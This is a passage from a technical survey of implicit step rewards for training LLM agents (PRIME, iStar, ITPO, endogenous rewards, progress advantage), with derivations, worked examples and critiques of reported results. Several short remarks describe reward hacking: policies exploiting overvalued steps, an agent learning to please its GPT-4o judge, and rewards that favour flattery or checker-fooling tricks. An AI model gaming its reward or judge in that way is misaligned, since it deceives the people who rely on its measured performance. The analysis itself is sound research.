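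However, this comparison favours the new method, which also received a baseline solution with "unknown" in every position, while the rival method did not. Contrasting the demonstrations with that baseline already points to the correct tools. Real mistakes also aren't labelled, and several people may make the same plausible one. Kim and colleagues did not train a policy on the learned scores. They acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice, in which case someone has to tune them.

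### From single answers to agents

RARO, R-AIRL and rePIRL have not been tested on agents that act over many steps, and the largest policy trained with any of them has 8 billion parameters. For such agents, InversePRM's results on household tasks are more relevant evidence that a classifier can learn from demonstrations without outcome labels.

A critic like RARO's could probably compare two finished purchases in the sneaker task by reading the instruction and both product pages. This comparison is closer to checking a Countdown answer than to solving a DeepMath problem. But a single judgment of the whole attempt would not solve credit assignment, and the critic could compare individual steps only at states the expert visited, as in StepAgent.

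Answer matching is harder to transfer to agent tasks. Two shoppers can buy different sneakers that both satisfy the instruction, so a purchase that differs from the expert's is not necessarily a failure. Corrupting expert traces is also harder. One can change a number in a written solution and leave the rest alone, but a different click in an agent's trajectory leads to a different page, and the recorded pages that follow would no longer make sense. A classifier could detect that mismatch without learning to tell good clicks from bad ones, so each altered action would have to run in the real environment to produce a usable example.

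## PRIME and iStar: step rewards learned from success and failure

An agent can also learn step rewards without an expert, from which of its own attempts succeeded. Choudhury's AgentPRM does this by averaging the final rewards of the attempts that pass through each step. PRIME and iStar instead train a second language model on complete attempts, both successful and failed. The log-ratio of this model's probabilities to those of a reference policy gives a reward for each token or step.

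### Step scores from labels on whole answers

The idea comes from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They train a language model $\pi_\phi$ to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and define its score for an answer $y$ to a problem $x$ as

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The training loss can be DPO on pairs of answers, or cross-entropy, which treats $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$ as the predicted probability that the answer is correct. Neither loss requires step labels. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the score splits into one term per token, and summing the terms within a step gives that step's reward. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM.

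Yuan and colleagues trained the implicit PRM on about 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each, then had it choose the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to new problems. Averaged over the three models that wrote the solutions, accuracy was 50.4% with the DPO loss and 48.4% with cross-entropy. A PRM trained on the same problems by Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by playing out several continuations, reached 47.8%. The gain in accuracy is small, but the cross-entropy version needed 38.8 times less computation than Math-Shepherd. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit PRM brought no improvement, though Yuan and colleagues warn that those labels are noisy.

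Much of the ability to rank solutions was there before this training, since ranking them by the starting model's own probabilities gave 45.8%. A model that scores solutions well can still be bad at solving problems. After training with DPO, the model solved only 25.8% of the problems itself, down from 45.2%, which is a good reason to keep the PRM and the policy separate.

### PRIME: retraining the scorer alongside the policy

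Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use these rewards for RL. In their method, PRIME, the policy, the PRM and a frozen reference policy all start as copies of one fine-tuned model. In each round the policy writes four answers to every problem, and a checker grades them. After dropping problems that are too easy or too hard, PRIME trains the PRM on the grades with cross-entropy. The advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$ is then

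$$A^i_t = \sum_{s \ge t}\gamma^{s-t}\big[r_\phi(y^i_s) - b_i\big] \;+\; \big[r_o(y^i) - \bar r_o^{\,-i}\big]$$

Here $r_o$ is the checker's grade and $\bar r_o^{\,-i}$ is the average grade of the other answers to the same problem. The second bracket alone is the advantage in RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), an RL algorithm much like GRPO. The first part sums the PRM's rewards for this token and all later ones, after subtracting a baseline $b_i$ from each, where $b_i$ is the average token reward of the other answers.

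Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming. After 240 training steps with PRIME, the model averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when trained using RLOO with the checker's grades alone. PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds instead of 531, which is 28% longer (the paper reports 24%), so PRIME still reached that reward about twice as fast.

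Retraining the PRM was essential. Cui and colleagues also tried a PRM that was trained on 500,000 additional answers and then kept fixed. At first it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with high accuracy, but it became less accurate as the policy's answers moved away from the PRM's training answers. Choudhury saw the same problem within a single round of AgentPRM. The PRM that started with no training and learned alongside the policy became more accurate over time.

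However, summing the rewards of later tokens accumulates the errors of an imperfect PRM, and the policy can exploit steps whose rewards are too high, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A method called PURE therefore replaces the sum with the lowest step reward. *Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels* also lists reward hacking as a weakness of implicit rewards, along with the heavy computation they require.

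### iStar: one reward per step

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the approach to agents. They posted their method, iStar, in September 2025 and published a revised version at the ICLR conference in 2026. One round of training works as follows:

1. The current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, attempts the same task eight times.
2. A checker or a judge model scores each attempt. Successes and failures at the same task form pairs.
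3. The PRM trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, applied to whole trajectories. The loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(R^+ - R^-)$, where $R^+$ and $R^-$ are the sums of the step rewards in the success and the failure.
4. The reward for each step, including the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts, is
$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$
5. The policy update uses the advantage $A = A^E + \alpha A^S$. The episode advantage $A^E$ compares the attempt's final score with the group's average, and the step advantage $A^S$ compares the step's reward with the average over all steps in the group. With GRPO, both are also divided by their standard deviations. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$.

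The paper is inconsistent about whether the rewards in a round come from the PRM before or after that round's training.

PRIME keeps its reference policy frozen, whereas iStar uses the policy that has just made the attempts. A positive reward in iStar therefore means that the PRM gives the action a higher probability than the current policy does. The reward goes to zero once the policy matches the PRM, so, like the output of GAIL's discriminator, it measures only the gap that remains.

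iStar also uses only the reward of the step itself, without adding the rewards of later steps. That avoids the accumulation of errors that affects PRIME.

### Two attempts with numbers

Suppose an agent makes two shopping attempts from the same page of search results and opens the right sneaker in both. In the first, it selects black and blue and buys, which succeeds. In the second, it reads the description and buys without selecting a colour, which fails. The third column below gives assumed ratios of the PRM's probability to the current policy's, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues used.

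| Attempt | Action | Ratio | Step reward | $A^S$ | $A^E + A^S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Open the sneaker | 1.0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Success | Select black and blue | 2.0 | 0.035 | 1.51 | 2.51 |
| Success | Buy | 1.2 | 0.009 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Failure | Open the sneaker | 1.0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| Failure | Read the description | 0.9 | −0.005 | −0.17 | −1.17 |
| Failure | Buy without a colour | 0.4 | −0.046 | −1.87 | −2.87 |

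The step rewards add up to 0.044 for the success and −0.051 for the failure. The gap is 0.095, so the PRM's loss on this pair is about 0.65, slightly below its starting value of 0.69. With final scores of 1 and 0, the episode advantages are +1 and −1.

Selecting the colour is reinforced most strongly, while buying without selecting a colour is the most strongly discouraged. Opening the sneaker gets +1.05 in one attempt and −0.95 in the other, so the two nearly cancel.

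However, reading the description gets −1.17 although it did no harm. With $\alpha = 1$, a step in this failed attempt avoids a penalty only if its reward is more than one standard deviation above the group's average. iStar varies the size of the penalty across the steps of a failed attempt, but it seldom removes the penalty from a step.

### Results in a shop and a puzzle

Liu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent sees a picture of a small room and pushes boxes onto targets. Their comparison includes GiGPO, a method that finds attempts which reached an identical state and compares the actions they took there. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, with the spread between runs:

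| Method | Unit of credit | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Whole attempt | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | Token | 81.5 ± 1.8 | not run |
| GiGPO | Step, at repeated states | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | Step | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

iStar's gain over RLOO is well outside the spread on both tasks. Its lead over GiGPO on WebShop is not, since 2.4 points is less than the spread of either method. The scores also come from the best point in each run, which tends to flatter methods whose results fluctuate.

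The VisualSokoban result is a little puzzling because the prompt supplies the board as an image. The policy is a vision-language model, but the PRM starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reads only text. The PRM presumably has to score a move from what the agent wrote about the board. If so, part of the gain may come from rewarding certain kinds of reasoning rather than from identifying good moves.

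VisualSokoban also has its own step rewards. The game gives 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, and subtracts 1 for pushing one off and 0.1 for each move. In an ablation with one training run per variant, RLOO reached 85.9%, RLOO with the game's step rewards 87.5%, and iStar 93.0%. The first version of the paper called the game's rewards "ground-truth process rewards", and the ICLR version more accurately calls them environmental. They are a designer's rule of thumb and suit this puzzle poorly, because pushing a box into a corner can make the room unsolvable but is penalized no more than any other move. The ablation therefore shows that an inferred reward did better than a crude designed one.

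How the rewards are combined also seems to matter. Adding the step rewards to the final score before computing a single advantage gave 81.3% success on WebShop, compared with 89.1% for the usual sum of two advantages. But these single-run results are hard to interpret, since the 89.1% is 2.6 points above iStar's three-run average. In another set of single runs on WebShop, Liu and colleagues found that success fell to 79.7% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 78.1% with $\alpha = 2$, little better than RLOO's 76.6% without step rewards. Either iStar needs careful tuning or the differences between single runs are largely noise.

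### The "14%" and "48%" gains in conversation

iStar needs only a ranking of attempts, so it can also use scores from a judge model. Liu and colleagues tested this on SOTOPIA, where two agents with private goals negotiate, persuade or cooperate in conversation. GPT-4o rates how well an agent achieved its goal from 0 to 10, and iStar counts ratings above 6 as successes.

The paper reports that iStar improves goal completion in the hard scenarios by 14% when the model talks to a copy of itself and by 48% when it talks to GPT-4o. Both percentages are wrong. On a 10-point scale, the ratings rose by 0.14 points (from 7.92 to 8.06) and 0.48 points (from 6.68 to 7.16), which are relative gains of 1.8% and 7.2%. The ICLR version has the same error in its introduction, results and conclusion.

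With the correct figures, the gain with GPT-4o as the partner is still clear, because the ratings varied by only 0.03 to 0.14 between runs. The gain in self-chat is not much larger than that variation. GPT-4o was both the partner and the judge in the more successful test, so the agent may have partly learned to produce replies that GPT-4o rates highly.

Liu and colleagues left PRIME out of the SOTOPIA comparison, saying that it works only with binary outcomes. But its cross-entropy loss accepts any label between 0 and 1, and Cui and colleagues used the fraction of tests passed as the reward for programming tasks. PRIME could have used the judge's ratings divided by 10.

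### ITPO: rewards for turns in a conversation with a user

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, ran PRIME on conversations with graded outcomes. Their own method, ITPO, trains the process reward model (PRM) as PRIME does, with a fixed reference policy and cross-entropy loss, but sums the token rewards within each assistant turn.

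The size of these turn rewards drifts during training, even for the same conversations. A variant called Norm-ITPO therefore uses them only to divide up the final score $R$. If $R_k$ is the total for turn $k$, that turn receives

$$\tilde R_k = R\cdot\frac{e^{R_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\eta}}$$

Take a conversation with a final score of 0.8 and three turns with totals of 2, 1 and 0. With $\eta = 1$, the turns receive about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A smaller $\eta$ concentrates the score on the best turn, and a larger one spreads it more evenly. No turn can receive a negative reward, so a bad turn in a successful conversation only gets a small share.

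Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with users simulated by a larger one. In the tutoring task, the student reveals a mathematical problem bit by bit, and the tutor has to ask for what is missing. In the writing task, the assistant drafts a document, and the measure is its overlap with a target text. In the medical task, it questions a patient before giving a diagnosis and a recommendation. With RLOO as the underlying algorithm, the results were:

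| Reward | Tutoring accuracy | Writing overlap | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random split among turns | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Split by a judge model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| PRIME | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The 34.4% gain in tutoring is in a score that combines accuracy with a penalty of about 5 points per 1,000 tokens. Norm-ITPO raised that score from 21.8 to 29.3, with 3.4 of the 7.5 points coming from accuracy and the rest from shorter replies. Plain ITPO did not improve tutoring accuracy. Its gains in writing and diagnosis are larger, but Wang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs.

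### Why token rewards do worse over many turns

A step's implicit reward is the sum of its tokens' implicit rewards, so it contains no information beyond them. Step and token rewards differ in how noisy they are when used to train the policy.

Suppose a step has 100 tokens, and each token's reward consists of a true signal of 0.1 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Training on these token rewards would raise or lower the probability of individual tokens largely at random. If the errors are independent, adding up the rewards over the whole step gives a signal of 10 and an error with a standard deviation of 10, which raises the ratio of signal to noise from 0.1 to 1. Real errors are not fully independent, so the benefit is smaller.

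PRIME's sum over later tokens adds to the problem for an agent, because it credits a word in the first turn with the errors in every later turn. Those turns may run to thousands of tokens. A mathematical answer is usually shorter, and no web pages or user replies interrupt it.

Wang and colleagues scored the same 400 conversations throughout training. The ranking of turns by reward settled early, long before the ranking of tokens. In one tutoring conversation, the tutor's first turn had the highest reward from the 20th update onwards, but the rewards for words such as "with" and "please" kept changing.

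The training results are consistent with this. When Liu and colleagues replaced iStar's step rewards with token rewards, the success rate fell from 89.1% to 82.0% on WebShop and from 93.0% to 89.1% on VisualSokoban. Each figure comes from one run, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But in Wang and colleagues' medical task, PRIME also did worse than using the final score alone, while summing the same kind of token rewards within each turn did better.

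Step rewards also have a drawback. If an agent reasons well and then clicks the wrong button in the same step, both get the same reward.

### What justifies the split among steps

iStar's PRM learns only from comparisons of whole trajectories, and those depend only on the sums of the step rewards. In the earlier example, moving 0.02 from "select black and blue" to "open the sneaker" would leave the successful attempt's total at 0.044. Liu and colleagues prove that their loss is equivalent to a preference model in which step rewards add up to a trajectory's score. They describe this as a guarantee that the method learns a step-wise reward function, but it doesn't explain why the split among the steps should be the right one.

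A better justification comes from Yuan and colleagues. The step rewards are log-ratios of two policies, and each policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in every state. One therefore can't freely move reward between steps. If the environment is deterministic, the rewards so far satisfy

$$r_1 + \cdots + r_t = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{r_\phi(\tau)/\beta}\,\Big|\,\text{first } t \text{ steps}\Big]$$

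where $r_\phi(\tau)$ is the total for the whole trajectory. The proof is short. The exponential is the product of the probability ratios at all the steps. The ratios for the first $t$ steps are already fixed. The later ones average to 1, because averaging $\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over actions drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ just adds up the probabilities in $\pi_\phi$.

The right side is a kind of expected final score if the reference policy finishes the attempt, so each step's reward is the change in that expectation. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy succeeds in half of its attempts. Under the PRM, every success is 1.8 times as probable as under the reference policy, and every failure is 0.2 times as probable. Opening the right sneaker raises the reference policy's chance of success to 75%. The average ratio becomes $0.75 \times 1.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 1.4$, so the reward for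 opening it is $\log 1.4 \approx 0.34$. If selecting the colour then makes success certain, its reward is $\log(1.8/1.4) \approx 0.25$. The purchase doesn't change the chance of success, so its reward is zero. The three rewards add up to $\log 1.8 \approx 0.59$, the final score of a successful attempt.

This is a sensible way to assign credit, and it is the only possible split once the totals of all trajectories are fixed. But it is not quite the same as the change in the chance of success. Yuan and colleagues prove that the expectation lies between the average final score, which it approaches when $\beta$ is large, and the best achievable score, which it approaches when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the total is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, up to a constant, and $\beta$ is 0.05. A mistake that cuts the chance of success from 100% to 10% then lowers the expectation by only about 0.12,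 and a second mistake that removes the last 10% lowers it by about 0.88. With ordinary averages, the drops would be 0.9 and 0.1. A small $\beta$ thus puts most of the penalty on the step that makes success impossible.

Two other limits matter more in practice. First, the identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It relates the PRM's step rewards to the PRM's own totals, which may be wrong for trajectories the PRM has never seen. Second, the PRM can't learn from a single pair which step mattered, because the DPO loss pushes up the log-probability of every action in the success equally and pushes down that of every action in the failure equally. It can learn this only from patterns across many attempts, which is also how GRPO eventually sorts good steps from bad. The PRM's advantage over GRPO is probably that it retains what it learned from earlier tasks and applies it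 to new attempts.

Second, the environment must respond predictably, as an online shop with fixed pages does. When responses vary unpredictably, as a user's do in conversation, the formula needs a correction for that randomness.

Wang and colleagues tested directly whether the split is any good. Three people chose the best and worst turns in 32 of the conversations and settled their disagreements. ITPO's rewards matched 47 of the 64 choices and Norm-ITPO's matched 48, while random guessing would match about 16. The PRM had never seen a label for a single turn, so it learned a good deal about which turns mattered from the final scores alone. Gemini 3 Pro matched 58 when asked to read the conversations and choose.

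## Reading rewards from models that are already trained

iStar needs no step labels, but it still has to train a second model on the agent's successes and failures. Two other methods skip that training and calculate a reward from language models that already exist. The endogenous reward uses the probabilities of a single model. Progress advantage compares a model that has been through RL with an earlier checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model from before that training.

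### The endogenous reward: logits as action values

A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, treat the logit of token $a$ in state $s$ as an action value $Q(s,a)$. The value of the state is then

$$V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a temperature. This is a soft version of the maximum, close to the largest logit when one token stands out. As in InversePRM, subtracting the value of the next state $s'$ from the value of the action gives the reward, a step known as inverting the soft Bellman equation:

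$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$, a token has a logit of 2 and the next state has a value of 1.5. The token's reward is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Adding 3 to every logit in the next state changes no probabilities, so next-token training does not favor either set of logits. But this token's reward falls to 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, and the next token's reward rises by 3. The rewards of single tokens are therefore partly arbitrary.

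The total for a complete response $\tau$ is not, because the values of the intermediate states cancel:

$$r(\tau) = \alpha\log\pi(\tau\mid s_1) + V(s_1)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt $s_1$, so of two responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher total is the one to which the model assigns the higher probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that responses that are frequent in the training data tend to get higher rewards.

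### Why this counts as inverse reinforcement learning

One can write maximum entropy IRL as the game behind InversePRM, with an added entropy bonus for the policy. The policy's best possible score is then $V(s_1)$. For one demonstration of $H$ tokens, the objective is therefore the demonstration's total reward minus $V(s_1)$. Substituting $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})$ for the reward gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

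if the value after the last token is zero. The right side is what ordinary next-token training maximises, so the logits of a perfectly trained model also solve the IRL problem. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a similar equivalence for supervised fine-tuning.

The algebra is right, but the result holds only for IRL that puts no restriction on the reward, and Ho and Ermon had already shown that such IRL only reproduces the expert's behaviour. The recovered reward therefore contains nothing beyond what the model had already learned by imitation. For a pre-trained model, the "expert" is whoever wrote the training text, so the reward measures how typical a response is of that text rather than how good it is.

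The derivation also requires a deterministic environment, which rules out many agent tasks.

### What the error bounds assume

Li, Xu and colleagues prove two bounds. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probability for any token in any state. First, when the endogenous reward is used to predict which of two responses is better, the predicted probability is off by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$. Second, under the true reward, a policy that maximises the endogenous reward falls short of the expert by at most $2\alpha H\varepsilon$, while a policy that imitates the expert may fall short by an amount that grows with $H^2\varepsilon$. They conclude that RL with the endogenous reward corrects the compounding errors of imitation.

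The proof assumes that the expert is optimal for the true reward plus an entropy bonus, and that RL finds the exact maximum. The definition of $\varepsilon$ is a bigger problem, because it covers every state, including ones that no training text contains. If the expert gives some unlikely token a probability of one in a thousand and the model gives it one in a million, $\varepsilon$ is at least 6.9. With $\alpha = 1$, the better bound is then $13.8H$, which is uninformative because the true reward is between 0 and 1 for each token, so no policy could fall short by more than $H$. Even when both bounds are informative, a lower upper bound does not prove that a policy is better, because the higher bound may just be loose.

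### How well a model's own probabilities judge responses

On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2%, compared with 70.1% for the best trained reward model tested. The endogenous reward scored higher on chat (84.7% to 69.5%) but 1 to 5 points lower on mathematics, code and safety. On the hardest comparisons, it was right 49.4% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the trained model was right 46.6% of the time.

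A prompt can change which responses get a higher reward. On academic questions, the preferred response got the higher reward 76.9% of the time with instructions for an academic setting, but 32.0% of the time with instructions for literature and art.

These results only weakly support the theory, for two reasons. First, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went through preference training and RL after its imitation stages, so the equivalence with IRL does not strictly apply to it, and the later training may explain why it judges well. Second, the experiments give later tokens less weight, which the theory does not. On RM-Bench, the weight shrinks by 7% per token until it reaches 0.03, after about 50 tokens. This weighting probably helps offset the bias of raw log-probabilities towards short responses, but it also stops the values of the intermediate states from cancelling, so the total depends on the arbitrary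 part of the logits.

### Progress advantage: a reward, or an advantage?

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, start from a model $\pi^*$ that has been through RL and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that it started from. They score each action by its log-ratio under the two. The derivation of implicit rewards in the background section covered a single action with an immediate reward. An agent's action also affects what comes later, so its action value takes the place of the reward:

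$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The average is over the environment's possible responses. The best policy under a KL penalty is again a tilted reference policy, and the same steps as before lead to

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Substituting the definition of $Q$ turns the right side into $r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$. So even in a deterministic environment, a step's log-ratio includes the change in value as well as the reward. Over a whole trajectory these changes cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V(s_1)$. Since $V(s_1)$ is the same for every attempt at the task, the summed log-ratios in a deterministic environment recover the total reward up to a constant.

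When a tool or a user responds unpredictably, the cancellation fails. One step ends with the expected value of the next state, but the following step begins with the value of the state that actually occurred. Adding up the steps gives

$$\sum_t r_t = V(s_1) + \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \sum_t\big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]\big)$$

The total reward is the sum of the starting point's value, the quality of the agent's choices, and luck. Suppose a live shop has the right sneaker in stock half the time. An agent types the same query in two attempts. It finds the sneaker in one and earns 1, and finds it sold out in the other and earns 0. The query has the same log-ratio both times because the agent typed it in the same state.

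The equation $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = Q - V$ still holds despite this randomness, because $Q$ already averages over it. Oh and colleagues therefore interpret the log-ratio as an advantage. Leaving out luck makes the log-ratio better for judging decisions, but worse for identifying which attempts succeeded.

### One state with numbers

If $\beta = 1$, the reference policy gives two actions equal probability, and the action values are 1 and 0, then $V = \log(0.5e + 0.5) \approx 0.62$.

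| Action | $Q$ | Reference policy | Trained policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select the colour | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Buy at once | 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.62 |

The log-ratios equal $Q - V$, as expected, but their average under the trained policy is $0.73 \times 0.38 - 0.27 \times 0.62 \approx 0.11$. An ordinary advantage would average zero, because its baseline is the policy's average action value, here 0.73. The baseline for the log-ratios is 0.62, which is that average minus the KL divergence of 0.11. Oh and colleagues' description of progress advantage as a comparison with the average action is therefore only approximately right.

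A trained model's own actions have a positive log-ratio on average, even when its choices are no better than usual, so a longer trajectory has a higher sum. Taking the mean over tokens removes this effect of length.

### Choosing among eight attempts

Oh and colleagues had each agent attempt every task eight times and kept the attempt with the highest progress advantage. The benchmarks were BFCL v4 (calls to software tools), WebShop, AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks) and the airline part of τ²-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer. The table gives success rates in percent. In a greedy attempt, the agent tries once and always writes its most probable token.

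| Benchmark (tasks) | Gemma4-4B: random pick | Greedy | Progress advantage | Qwen3.5-9B: random pick | Greedy | Progress advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (200) | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| WebShop (100) | 41.6 | 32.0 | 45.0 | 26.4 | 21.0 | 42.0 |
| AgentDojo (97) | 38.8 | 48.5 | 43.3 | 89.0 | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| τ²-bench airline (50) | 34.5 | 34.0 | 48.0 | 64.8 | 60.0 | 72.0 |
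| Average | 33.1 | 33.4 | 38.8 | 54.7 | 54.6 | 62.1 |

A perfect judge, which picks a successful attempt whenever there is one, would average 45.4% and 67.5%. Progress advantage closes about half of the gap between a random pick and that limit. ThinkPRM-14B, a reward model trained on mathematical reasoning, averaged 33.6% and 54.9%, hardly better than a random pick. But on BFCL v4 and AgentDojo, one greedy attempt matched or beat best-of-eight selection with a fraction of the compute.

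In a separate WebShop test with attempts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, picking an attempt at random succeeded 31% of the time, and picking by progress advantage succeeded 35% of the time. Oh and colleagues also retrained the AgentPRM of Xi and colleagues on 8,000 WebShop attempts, and it reached 33%. Oh and colleagues then trained a copy of the agent on WebShop with GRPO and scored the same attempts by comparing the copy with the original, which raised the success rate to 38%. This set-up is closer to the theory than any other on these benchmarks, because the original agent is the correct reference policy and the training task matches the test. The test had only 100 tasks, so these differences amount to a handful of purchases.

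### Predicting success and locating errors

The same score can estimate whether an attempt succeeded. AUROC measures how well it does this, as the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read and judged each conversation.

| Agent | Airline: progress advantage | Airline: Sonnet 4.6 | Retail: progress advantage | Retail: Sonnet 4.6 |
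|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

Sonnet was clearly better on retail for three of the four agents. Progress advantage's airline results look good, but they come from only 50 conversations per agent. Qwen3-14B succeeded in only six of its 50, and the 95% interval for its score is 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement.

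The successful and failed airline conversations already had different scores near the start, before the agent had done much. An advantage should not depend on how hard the task is, so this early gap suggests that the score partly reflects the type of request. Such a score can help predict success without showing which actions were good.

Locating errors is a more direct test of credit assignment. Oh and colleagues used 184 failed attempts by teams of GPT-4o agents. Each attempt had a label for the earliest decisive mistake, and they predicted that this mistake was at the step with the lowest score. On the attempts by a hand-crafted team, progress advantage came close to AgenTracer, a model trained on 2,500 labelled failures. This is encouraging, since small open models were scoring the actions of a different model. But all the methods, including AgenTracer, had low accuracy.

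### How much the choice of average matters

Progress advantage gives each token a score, and these scores have to be combined into one for each step and then one for the whole attempt. Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations and report the best for each setting. For airline conversations, the best combination averaged the highest token score from each step. For retail, it used the lowest token score in the last step. They suggest that a retail task often depends on one final action, such as a refund, while an airline request involves negotiation throughout. This explanation is plausible, but they found the pattern on the same tasks whose results they report.

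Reporting the best of 25 scores inflates the result for progress advantage, and the rival methods' scores were not selected this way. With one fixed combination for all settings, progress advantage still ranked first of eight methods at choosing among attempts. At predicting success, its average rank over the eight settings worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, barely ahead of ThinkPRM-14B at 4.12. These results may still be inflated, because the fixed combinations had already done well on the same tasks.

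A fairer comparison uses the best of 25 combinations for each method, including the simplest alternatives. Progress advantage then averaged an AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.695 for the reference model's log-probability alone and 0.679 for the trained model's log-probability alone. Comparing the two models therefore improved AUROC by only about 0.04 over the better single-model score.

### A test with the right reference policy

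Developers rarely publish the checkpoint from which RL started. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Oh and colleagues used the base model instead, which has only been pre-trained. The log-ratio then includes everything the model learned after pre-training, such as how to format a tool call or address a user. They had a later checkpoint only for Olmo3, which had already been trained with DPO.

To measure how much a wrong reference hurts selection, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a PPO-based algorithm on two puzzles and chose the best of 128 attempts at each of 64 new instances. On Sokoban, a deterministic box-pushing game, progress advantage with the true reference chose a successful attempt every time, as expected from the theory. With the base model as the reference, it beat a random pick by only 4.1 points. Averaging the weights of the base and trained models recovered about 60% of the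 difference.

In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a slippery grid where a move goes as intended 80% of the time. Picking with any of the three references beat picking at random by a similar amount, but stayed far below a perfect judge. Much of that gap is probably due to luck, which the log-ratio leaves out by design. A judge with access to the final message could check whether the agent had reached the goal. Having the right reference therefore made little difference in the environment with random responses, even though the theory was meant to cover that case.

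The Sokoban result shows that the idea works when its conditions hold, but most of the benchmark results come from the weaker set-up with a base model. Averaging weights does not reliably fix this. On airline conversations, the simple average mostly made predictions worse, although a more elaborate method of merging the two models improved them.

### Whether released models are optimal

The equation for progress advantage also holds only if the trained model is optimal for its training reward, given the KL penalty. Oh and colleagues call this assumption "barely falsifiable", because developers seldom publish their training details. Many developers also train models in several stages with different rewards.

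Many RL algorithms have no KL penalty and instead clip the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping has a similar effect, since a ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ keeps the KL divergence below about $\epsilon^2/2$. But these algorithms clip relative to the policy that produced the latest batch of attempts, so the model can move far from where it started over hundreds of updates. Even if the divergence stayed small, the log-ratio would be an advantage only if the policy had the tilted form.

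Even an optimal model would reveal only the advantage under the reward its developers used. If that reward favoured flattery or tricks that fool a checker, those actions would get high scores too.

### Training a policy on these signals

One might hope to train a model on its own log-ratio and repeat. With the same KL penalty as before, the objective would be

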